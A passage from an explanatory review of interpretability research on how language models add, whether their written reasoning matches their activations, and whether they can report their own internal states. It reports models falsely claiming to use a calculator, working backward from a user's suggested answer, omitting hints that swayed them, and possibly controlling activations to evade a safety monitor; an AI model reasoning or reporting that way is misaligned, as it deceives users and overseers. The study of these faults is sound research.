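The replacement model adds another uncertainty because it may not behave like the original. Ameisen and colleagues made matching changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew over later layers. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that interventions reduce this problem but do not remove it. The original model produces the changed answer, so a bad replacement model would tend to predict effects that do not appear. But the features that researchers manipulate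 still come from the replacement model.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced addition through individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder, and found the same types of features as in Haiku, including ones for the last digit and the tens digit of a sum. This makes it less likely that the features in Haiku are artifacts of the transcoder, although it does not show that the two models add in exactly the same way.

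### Arithmetic in other models

Studies of other models also find that they combine several partial calculations into an answer. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and push the output towards numbers that fit that pattern.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three models represent numbers on a helix, which combines position along a line with positions on several circles. Position along the line represents a number's size. On a circle of period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and the model can add two numbers by adding their angles, as with hours on a clock. A single circle leaves the answer ambiguous. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) gives the example of 8 plus 6, where the answer 14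 shares a position with 4, 9 and 19 on a circle of period 5 but not on a circle of period 20. Ameisen and colleagues regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of this method.

The evidence on carrying is less consistent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a Llama model has an internal "carry the one" variable. Researchers copied activations from sums with a carry into sums without one, and the reverse. The first results suggested that the carry appeared in the middle layers at the last token. But the predicted effect disappeared when they copied from randomly chosen sums, in which the rest of the answer also differed, so the first result had depended on how they paired the sums.

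*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely independent circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and concluded that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that probes on Qwen3-4B could read both the sum of a column's digits and the carry from about layer 24. So some models encode carries, at least when adding longer numbers, but the column sum and the carry appear together rather than one after the other, as they do in the school method.

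Larger models' addition mistakes also often involve carries. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributed 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's to misaligned digits or mistakes with carries. This doesn't show that either model carries internally, because a model that combined a last digit with a slightly wrong estimate could make similar errors.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 36+59 comparison on a newer Claude model. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on his introspection tests. He also found that different forms of introspection probably rely on different mechanisms, so a model that does better on those tests may not explain its arithmetic any better.

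The closest recent study, Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), concerns reasoning that a model writes while it adds. Dalton tested versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, from successive stages of its training. Dalton could read the carries from the model's activations with probes, but attempts to change them mostly failed. Swapping the part of the activations that seemed to hold the carry, in 64 pairs of sums with opposite carries, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the earliest version and 12.5% for the final one. Directly copying activations at one layer never produced it. Either the model does not use the information the probes read, or the interventions missed the places where it does.

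The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the model's attention to individual statements in its written working and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version, blocking statements about carries changed those predictions more than blocking randomly chosen statements did. So a carry that Olmo writes can influence the digits that follow, whereas Claude wrote "carried the 1" after it had given its answer.

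## Written reasoning checked step by step against activations

A model that reasons before it answers writes its reasoning while still working on the problem. It can use one written step to work out the next, as Olmo did with the carries in its sums, and researchers can compare each step with the activations as the model writes it. Lindsey and colleagues did this for three pieces of reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the text matched the computation in only one.

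### One square root and two cosines

One step in the first problem required the model to find the square root of 0.64. The attribution graph for that step shows the model taking the square root of 64, as a reader of its text would assume.

The second problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly. It wrote that it was using a calculator, which was false because it had none, and gave a number. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, so the model was probably guessing. But the researchers can't rule out a computation that their method missed. For example, the model might have used the fact that the cosine of a random angle is more likely to be near 1 or −1 than near 0.

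In the third problem, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and then multiplied it by 5. The graph shows that the model worked backward from the user's answer. The user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, and these produce the 0.8. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8, so someone who checked only the number could have missed how the model got it.

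When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. They then varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always ended at the suggested answer. In the square-root problem, the model still found that the square root of 64 is 8 and always reached the correct answer, though with some second-guessing.

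The researchers chose these examples knowing roughly what they would find, and they call the set-up somewhat artificial. The graph also doesn't show why the model relied on the user's answer, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can check written reasoning without access to activations by varying the suggested answer. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint that favours one option. If the model switches to that option and its reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues built such a test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Anthropic used it on newer models in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often left out misleading hints in this way, according to Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching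 rationalization in the act*.

This test needs both runs. A model that picks the hinted option in a single run may have followed the hint or may have picked that option anyway, and its reasoning can look the same in either case. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether the activations differ between these cases. They gave three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters questions from four benchmarks, with hints pointing to each option in turn. Each hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a tag in the question's formatting. The researchers used the paired runs to work out which responses the hint had changed, removed those whose reasoning mentioned the hint, and trained probes on the rest.

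At the end of the reasoning, a probe identified the option the hint had favoured with more than 86% accuracy for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, and with lower accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B. It could do this even when the model had rejected the hint, so finding the hint in the activations does not show that it influenced the answer. The probe's accuracy was high when the reasoning began, fell nearly to chance in the middle, and rose again as the model approached its answer.

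Other probes predicted whether the hint would change, or had changed, the answer. Before the model had written any reasoning, they did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, did after reading all of it. At the end of the reasoning, they did better than GPT-5 nano, although a stronger model might have narrowed the gap. The probes were trained on labels from the behavioural test, so they cannot replace it, but they can check a single response without running the question again.

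### Answers that can be read before the text reaches them

Written reasoning can also leave out how close the model already is to an answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested whether the answer could be predicted from activations at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The tests covered five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question. For each pairing of model and question type, the researchers built a probe from the average activations before "yes" and "no" answers, like the earlier probe for happy and sad. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

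| Task | AUC across the five models | Gemma 2 9B: accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% and 88.6% |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% and 87.8% |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% and 89.0% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% and 89.6% |

The answer was hardest to read in advance on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most.

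The researchers also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing, to push it towards the wrong answer. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. In one example, a model that had reasoned correctly about Lionel Messi now wrote that he is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. In other cases, the model's premises stayed true but its conclusion no longer followed from them. The push continued at every token, so it may have changed the reasoning directly. The experiment therefore does not establish that an answer fixed in advance shaped the text.

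Removing the reasoning is a better test of whether the model needed it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task. So the models could answer these questions without written reasoning, but text in the prompt could still change their answers.

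In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer at different points in its reasoning. The first used a probe to predict the answer from the activations up to that point. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. The third used a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read only the text and named an answer if the model seemed to have settled on one.

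On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. The researchers also measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement, where a value near 0 means that they improved together. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in that model.

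One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe predicted option B with over 90% confidence before R1 had written anything, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe also favoured option B at first. When R1's reasoning turned to a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

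Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like the first example performative. These measurements cannot establish that the reasoning is a show for the reader, as the word suggests, because a person who is almost sure of an answer may also go through the alternatives as a check. But most of the text added little to R1's accuracy on MMLU. Stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

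R1's expressions of doubt were more informative. It backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout, compared with 4.5% in other responses. The researchers found no consistent link between the timing of these remarks and changes in the probe's output, so a single "wait" is not good evidence that the model's preferred answer has just changed.

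A probe for the final answer can also succeed simply because the model is about to write that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), using artificial logic puzzles with several candidate answers. They took the activations just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to read the next candidate it would mention and another to read its final answer. The first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. In the model's conclusion, the final answer was readable 85.7% of the time one token before it appeared, but only at chance 16 tokens before. A probe that succeeds just before the answer appears therefore doesn't show that the model chose it much earlier.

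The early answers on MMLU are harder to explain in this way. When Han and colleagues made a similar comparison there with Qwen3-8B, the final answer was easier to read from the activations than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe was not simply solving the questions itself. The two experiments used different models, tasks and types of probe, and the researchers could not determine which difference reversed the result. One difference fits the results of the other studies. Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance on the logic puzzles without written reasoning, but got 51.1% right with it.

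### Answers that form as the model writes

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tracked the intermediate results and the final answer. A typical problem was "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". After three worked examples, the model wrote B=2+3, B=5, A=1+5 and A=6, copying some equations in between. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token and layer, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000 others that contained none of the same sums.

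Before Qwen2.5-7B started to write, the best probes could read the value of variable A in 17.9% of problems and that of variable B in 50.5%. Both became readable almost without error during the reasoning, B in the equation that gives its value and A in the last equation. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters all followed this order. Some problems included a third variable that did not affect the answer, and no probe of Qwen2.5-7B could read that variable's value more than 44% of the time. The model seems not to have computed every value it could, though this one may have been present in a form that these simple probes cannot read.

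Kudo and colleagues then ran Qwen2.5-7B on two problems with different answers and copied activations between them, a method known as activation patching. Copying activations from the written reasoning could make the model give the other problem's answer, while copying them from the problem statement had little effect. The strongest effects came from the most recent relevant equation. For example, the 5 in "A=1+5" depended much more on the activations at "B=5" than on those at "B=2+3", so the model was apparently using the result it had written down rather than adding 2 and 3 again.

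These conditions were unusually favourable to faithful reasoning, because the worked examples prescribed every step and the problems contained no hints and had no familiar answers. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied freer reasoning in three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. Written reasoning raised the three models' accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about ten percentage points, compared with about five for the full R1.

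Zhang and colleagues ran a patching experiment on dozens of pairs of questions. One pair asked whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. They copied the activations at one token near the end of the reasoning from the run on one question into the run on the other. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch to the other answer, the effect reached about 0.5. The token was part of a closing phrase that already stated the conclusion, so the experiment shows that the answer depends on that conclusion but does not test whether the earlier steps produced it.

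Zhang and colleagues also used activations to examine an unexplained step in the text. While simplifying an algebraic expression, the smallest model wrote "C is 0", and its answer was wrong. An attention head that tends to follow the reasoning attended strongly to an earlier statement that the coefficient of r³ was 0. The model may have mistakenly used that coefficient's value for the constant term C, but attention alone doesn't prove this.

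The activations behind a wrong chain of thought can still lead to the right answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on school mathematics problems. The models solved 84.6% and 89.2% of them with written reasoning, but only 8.7% and 19.8% without it. The researchers copied the activations at a single token of the reasoning into a run where the prompt asked for only the answer. For more than 99% of problems, including nearly all those the models had got wrong with written reasoning, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

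That figure overstates how much the activations contained. The researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half the layers, which for Llama means 2,400 attempts at one problem with a 150-token text. Depending on the layer, 18% to 35% of the copies worked. When the researchers replaced the activations in successful copies with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

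Even when copying worked, the copied activations also may not have contained a solution. Activations copied from verbs and names worked best, and often made the model write out its reasoning after all. Those copied from numbers in the calculations tended to produce short answers that were usually wrong. So the copied activations may often have prompted the model to work through the problem again. Mehrafarin and colleagues show that a failed chain of thought usually contains a usable starting point. This is weaker evidence of a gap between what the model writes and what it computes than a hidden correct answer would be.

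### How much depends on needing the written steps

The answer tends to be readable from the activations before the reasoning begins on questions about facts and social norms, and to form during the reasoning on multi-step arithmetic and logical deduction. The timing also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that on the same MMLU questions, the answer was readable earlier in the full R1 than in smaller models trained to imitate it. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance. If this holds more generally, a chain of thought may be less informative when a more capable model answers the same question.

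A model may also use written steps even when it could often answer correctly without them. In tests by Kudo and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of problems like the one above without writing any intermediate steps, and 99.5% when it wrote only the intermediate result. When it wrote the steps in full, its answers still depended on them. So a model's ability to answer directly does not show that it ignored its written reasoning in a particular case.

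Written steps can also be unfaithful when the model needs them to solve the problem. Haiku could not find the cosine of 23423 without a long calculation, so it claimed to use a calculator it did not have or worked backwards from the user's answer. Its written reasoning was accurate for the square root of 64, which it could compute. Reasoning seems most likely to be faithful on problems that the model can solve in written steps but not at once.

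Even then, the reasoning may leave out other influences on the answer. The models that Mirtaheri and Belkin tested resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them much more on commonsense questions, perhaps because a calculation gives the model something to check a wrong hint against. Comparing accuracy with and without written reasoning is an easy way to estimate how much the text matters for a type of question, but it cannot show whether a particular step is faithful.

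## Asking a model to predict readings of its own activations

A sentence of written reasoning rarely corresponds to one thing that researchers can measure in the activations. Researchers can instead measure the activations first, turn the measurement into a simple label, and ask the model to predict the label. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, using a design from neuroscience called neurofeedback. In one kind of neurofeedback experiment, a volunteer looks at pictures of spiders while a program converts their brain activity into a fear score and displays it. The volunteer tries to lower the score using any mental strategy, such as imagining lovely spiders. Ji-An and colleagues calculated a similar score from a language model's activations and tested whether the model could predict or change it.

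### How a sentence gets its label

The sentences came from Ethics, a dataset of short first-person descriptions of actions, some acceptable and some not. For example, "I told my baby I loved her when she cried" is acceptable, while the same sentence with "hated" in place of "loved" is a moral violation.

To label a sentence like this, the researchers run it through the model, take the residual stream at one layer, and average it over the sentence's tokens. They then measure how far this average points in a chosen direction:

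score = average activation · direction

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. A cut-off turns the score into a label. For example, with a cut-off of 0, the sentence with "loved" would get the label 1 if it scored 2.1, and the one with "hated" would get the label 0 if it scored −1.7.

Ji-An and colleagues chose directions in two ways. They trained a probe to separate acceptable actions from violations. They also used principal component analysis, which doesn't use the moral labels and finds the directions along which the activations vary most from sentence to sentence. The first component accounts for the most variation, and each later one accounts for less.

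The model then reads a conversation with up to hundreds of sentences, each followed by its label, and has to label a new sentence. All the labels in one conversation come from the same direction. The model isn't told what the labels mean, so it has to work out the rule from the examples.

Llama 3.1 8B became more accurate as it saw more examples. It learned the probe's labels fastest and most accurately. It also learned labels based on principal components, and did better on the early components than on the later ones. But it performed well below an "ideal observer", a theoretical upper limit on how accurately the labels could be predicted from the activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor some directions in their activations, which form a "metacognitive space" much smaller than the full space of activations.

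They think the method's advantage is that it specifies exactly which internal quantity the model has to report. They do not claim that their experiment reveals anything beyond learning a task from examples in the prompt, which is an ordinary ability of language models.

### What the text alone gives away

Someone who sees a few dozen of these labelled sentences will notice that kind acts get a 1 and cruel ones a 0. They can then label the next sentence without knowing anything about the model's activations, and the model may be doing the same.

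Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make this objection and set two conditions for introspection. They require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states beyond what the input provides. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was produced by guessing".

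Privileged access needs a more exact definition, because anyone with the text and the weights could recompute a model's activations. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* therefore defines a model as introspecting if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues tested the neurofeedback result against some third parties that use very little computation.

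In a test with the moral probe, the dataset's moral labels were shuffled at random before the probe was trained. The resulting direction has nothing to do with morality, but it is still a direction in the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle predict the labels derived from it. Accuracy fell almost to the majority baseline, the score for always giving the more common label, for the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and for a Qwen model.

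This control is hard to pass because the Llama models saw fewer examples than their activations have dimensions, too few to identify an arbitrary direction. Singh and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen model, which could take in enough examples, and got the same result. But Ji-An and colleagues had already said that models can report only some directions, and an arbitrary one is unlikely to be among them. The control shows that the model's success depended on the labels having a meaning, but the model might still have access to directions that do mean something.

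The control for the principal components is more damaging. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. They averaged these over each sentence, so a classifier received little information beyond roughly which words the sentence contained. With the same number of examples, the classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. For Llama 3.1 70B, they predicted the first component's labels almost perfectly.

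So an outsider using a method that takes much less computation does at least as well as the model, and the experiment fails the test of privileged access. The model may still have used its activations in some special way and happened to do no better than the classifiers. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that a better version of the experiment could pass the test.

### Predicting the strength of a belief

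In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a quantity that seems harder to guess from the text. They gave models questions with a false claim attached. In one prompt, they wrote that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, and then asked who manufactured it. The model had learned in training that the answer is Nissan, so the two answers compete.

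To measure how strongly "Fiat" is present while the model reasons, the researchers take the vector at one layer and one step of its reasoning. They paste it over the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and let the model continue. They repeat this with the same vector pasted at several layers. The vector scores 1 if "Fiat" appears in any of the continuations, and 0 otherwise. The average score across vectors from different layers and steps is the belief dominance of "Fiat". They calculate the same for "Nissan" and sort the scores into low, middle and high.

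The model then saw 30 labelled questions and had to predict the category of other questions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 3 70B was right 46% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On questions about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma was right 39% to 43% of the time, while Llama was barely above chance.

Singh and colleagues retested the factual questions with classifiers that saw only the input embeddings of two names, and nothing of the claim or its supposed source. On a test set with equal numbers in each category, the results were:

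| | Llama: true answer | Llama: false answer | Gemma: true answer | Gemma: false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from 30 examples | 47% | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Classifier given the subject and the false answer | 49% | 51% | 53% | 50% |
| Classifier given the true and false answers | 50% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

Llama's best published score, 54% for the false answer, falls to 39% here, so the unequal sizes of the categories in the original test had raised it a lot. Although the classifiers had the advantage of learning from 450 questions while the model learned from 30, they show that the two names contain enough information to do the task at least as well as the models did. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers picked up something like how common a name is, because models recall facts about familiar things more reliably and are harder to talk out of them.

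Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had tried to rule out this kind of explanation. While the model read the question, they injected a vector that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. Gemma then predicted "high" for the false answer on 47% of factual questions, up from 17%, and for the true answer on 23%, down from 35%. Llama's predictions also shifted on factual questions, but not on the pronoun questions.

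Singh and colleagues reply that the model may be estimating the label from its representations of the two names, and that the injection disturbs this estimate. This seems right, but the intervention still shows that the predictions were grounded in a limited sense. Because the text was the same in both conditions, the predictions must have depended partly on the model's internal state. It is still unclear whether the model was reporting how strong a belief was or answering as if the prompt had put more emphasis on "Fiat".

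### Changing the score without changing the words

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to raise or lower the score, partly because a model that can do this might evade a safety monitor that reads its activations. The models succeeded to some extent, especially in later layers. The effect was much larger when the models wrote their own sentence than when the researchers supplied one. A model that writes its own sentence can change the score by describing a kind act, which needs no access to its activations.

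Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, argue that even the version with supplied sentences reveals too much, because the model can tell from the labelled examples what the score measures. In their redesign, the model repeats one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it receives a score and tries to raise it, with no hint of what the score measures. In some sessions the score rewards one side of a probe, such as positive sentiment, in others it rewards the opposite side, and in the rest it is random.

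A model in control of its activations should move them in opposite directions under the two opposite rules. But in the middle layer, with neutral sentences from film reviews, the probe's reading became more positive under all three rules, including the random one. Some combinations of model, dataset and layer showed a statistically significant effect of the rule, but these effects were small and inconsistent across the four models and three datasets.

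*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could really control its activations. It could use access to its activations to choose which sentences to write, or it could change how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it. Having a different model write the sentences rules out the first. Neither kind of control would show that a model can report what its activations are, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about self-reports.

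### Ratings of mood during a conversation

The neurofeedback experiments teach the model a label through examples, and those examples reveal the answer. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) asked models to rate their own state without giving them examples. Each model had 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday subjects, such as planning meals or negotiating over a job. At every turn, Martorell copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the 0-to-9 question described earlier about happiness, interest, focus or impulsiveness. Martorell then discarded the copy so that no rating could influence a later one. A probe measured the corresponding state over the model's last reply before the question.

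The models kept choosing the same few digits, so Martorell also used the probabilities they gave to the other digits:

expected rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 to the digits 6, 7 and 8, its expected rating is 7.0. If the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the most likely digit is still 7, but the expected rating rises to 7.3.

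In Llama 3.2 3B, the rank correlation between this rating and the probe ranged from 0.40 to 0.76 across concepts, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. The relationship was much closer for some concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, but it only partly reappeared in models from other families. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also moved the ratings the expected way. Martorell concluded that numerical self-reports could be a practical way to track a model's emotive states.

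The objection about the input applies to the correlations. A tense conversation about a job offer might lower both the probe's score and the rating, and someone reading the transcript could predict both. An input-only control would give the transcript to another model or a simple classifier and measure how well it predicted the probe's score.

In their later work, *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi consider whether the ratings merely reflect the conversation. They reply that pushing the activations changes the ratings, so the ratings depend on an internal state. This is a good reply to the claim that the text fully explains the ratings. But the argument over the injected "Fiat" applies here too, since a model pushed towards happiness may choose a higher number for the same reason that it writes more cheerful replies.

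The later work also found a much weaker link between the ratings and the state before the question, although it used a different statistic. It compared each model's rating of itself with its ratings of "the assistant" and of the user. Depending on the concept, the standardised association between the self-rating and the rating of the assistant was 0.31 to 0.44, and between the self-rating and the rating of the user it was 0.27 to 0.38. For focus, the self-rating was closer to the rating of the user than to the rating of the assistant. A report on the model's own state should not be so close to its rating of someone else's. A general impression of the conversation would explain the similarity.

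Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were better at distinguishing themselves from the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the state they were asked to rate. Martorell and Bianchi now advise against using such a rating as a measure unless researchers have shown that it tracks the model's state before the question was asked. They also acknowledge that their probes may measure the emotion expressed in the text rather than a separate internal state. If so, a careful reader might estimate the probe's score as well as the model can, and an accurate rating would not show that the model has privileged access to its own states.

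### Whether self-knowledge needs a second-order representation

Even a test that established privileged access would not satisfy Singh and colleagues, because a model could predict its answer to a question by silently working the answer out. An outsider could not do that as easily, but the model would only have answered the question, without representing anything about its own processing. Singh and colleagues compare this distinction to the one between computer programs that only use the values in their memory and programs that can also obtain a description of those values and act on it.

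Accurate reports don't show which of these a model is doing. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the vector at some token is unusually long. The rule might catch every intervention that researchers make, but it would only be detecting long vectors. They would be more impressed by a signal that responded to many kinds of abnormal processing, that the model also used for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and that was distinguishable from simple cues like length. They say they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They also applied the condition to experiments with planted concepts, adding a control that changes only the prompt.

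Lindsey, who argues that models have some introspective awareness, shares the critics' demand that a report derive from an internal representation of the state itself. *Missing the Subject*, a philosophical paper, argues that a "lightweight" account of introspection fails to capture it as a distinct ability. On that account, a system introspects if it represents its own mental states in a way that lets them guide its behaviour.

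But some philosophers deny that people usually know their own minds by inspecting them. Peter Carruthers argues that people work out their own thoughts by the same kind of inference they use on others. Alex Byrne argues that people find out whether they believe it will rain by considering whether it will rain, so they look at the weather, not into their minds. A model in the neurofeedback experiment could similarly predict the reading for a sentence by considering whether the action described was wrong. Its prediction would usually be right, because the wrongness of the action also affects the reading.

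Singh and colleagues accept that such accounts are easier to satisfy. They criticize the idea that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their activations, but they do not attribute this idea to the researchers whose work they examine. Their second condition is a reasonable test of that idea, but it looks too strict as a test of self-knowledge in general, since on Carruthers's account people would often fail it too.

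Privileged access is the more important of the two conditions for someone who wants to learn about a model by asking it. A model that infers its state from the text may be right, but another model could give the same answer from the same text. The rule about long vectors involves nothing second-order, but it would still be useful because a person reading the conversation could not see that anyone had altered the activations. It would not help if someone altered them without making the vectors longer.

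## Planting a concept in the activations and asking the model about it

The neurofeedback experiments did not establish privileged access because a reader could infer the labels from the sentences. Lindsey avoided this problem with concept injection. He added the activation pattern of a known concept, such as bread, to a Claude model's activations while it processed unrelated text, and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The text was the same whether or not he had added the pattern, so nobody could work out the answer by reading it.

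Lindsey set the model's internal state himself because a model can imitate descriptions of thoughts from its training data, regardless of what is happening inside it. He therefore knew on every trial whether he had injected a concept and, if so, which one.

### From a word to an injected thought

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, at the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of similar recordings for other words:

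concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

The subtraction removes what these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a user is asking for information. To inject the concept, he added the vector to the residual stream at the same layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

In a prompt, the experimenters told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials. They then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection started just before this question and continued until the end of the answer. Sham trials used the same prompt without an injection.

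Lindsey first asked the model whether there was an injected thought, because a model asked only to name the thought can answer correctly without having recognised anything about its state before it writes the word. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about", as it would in any case, and the push then makes it write "love". The same push doesn't supply the answer to the yes-or-no question in any obvious way.

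Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, named the right concept, and included a yes before any mention of the concept.

### What Claude Opus 4.1 noticed

Lindsey tested 50 randomly selected words. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials, and Opus 4 did about as well. None of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where nothing was injected. A "yes" from Opus 4.1 was therefore good evidence of an injection, but a "no" was only weak evidence that there hadn't been one. Luck can't explain the successes, since the model would have had to guess both that a word had been injected and which word it was. The 20% figure is probably slightly too high, because it comes from the best of many settings.

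In one published example, Lindsey made the vector by subtracting the activations for ordinary text from those for text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought "overly intense", which nobody can check. Lindsey considers only the detection and basic identification verified, and suspects that models make up many other details.

The success rate peaked at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Injections at later layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without reporting anything unusual, or report it only after writing the word. In one answer, the model was denying that it had detected a thought when it wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, said this was odd, and changed its answer. Lindsey doesn't count cases like this as successes, because the model could have inferred the injection from its own text.

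Detection also depended on the strength of the injection. The model didn't report a concept that was injected too weakly, and a concept injected too strongly dominated its output. With a strong injection of "dust", for instance, the model claimed to perceive a speck of dust, and at even higher strengths its text was often garbled. Detection sometimes failed between these extremes too. After an injection of "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

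Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the usual setting. Detection therefore depended on more than the size of the change. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, although the words the model then named followed no pattern.

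Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the model's reports. The first was that an injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. But when he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not say yes more often. The second was that injecting a concept such as bread might make the model more likely to talk about bread, and that it might claim to detect a thought because doing so lets it bring bread up. He therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

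Opus 4.1 did much worse than in the main experiment when the prompt did not explain the set-up. Lindsey asked it whether it was experiencing anything unusual. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

### A forced word and an unspoken one

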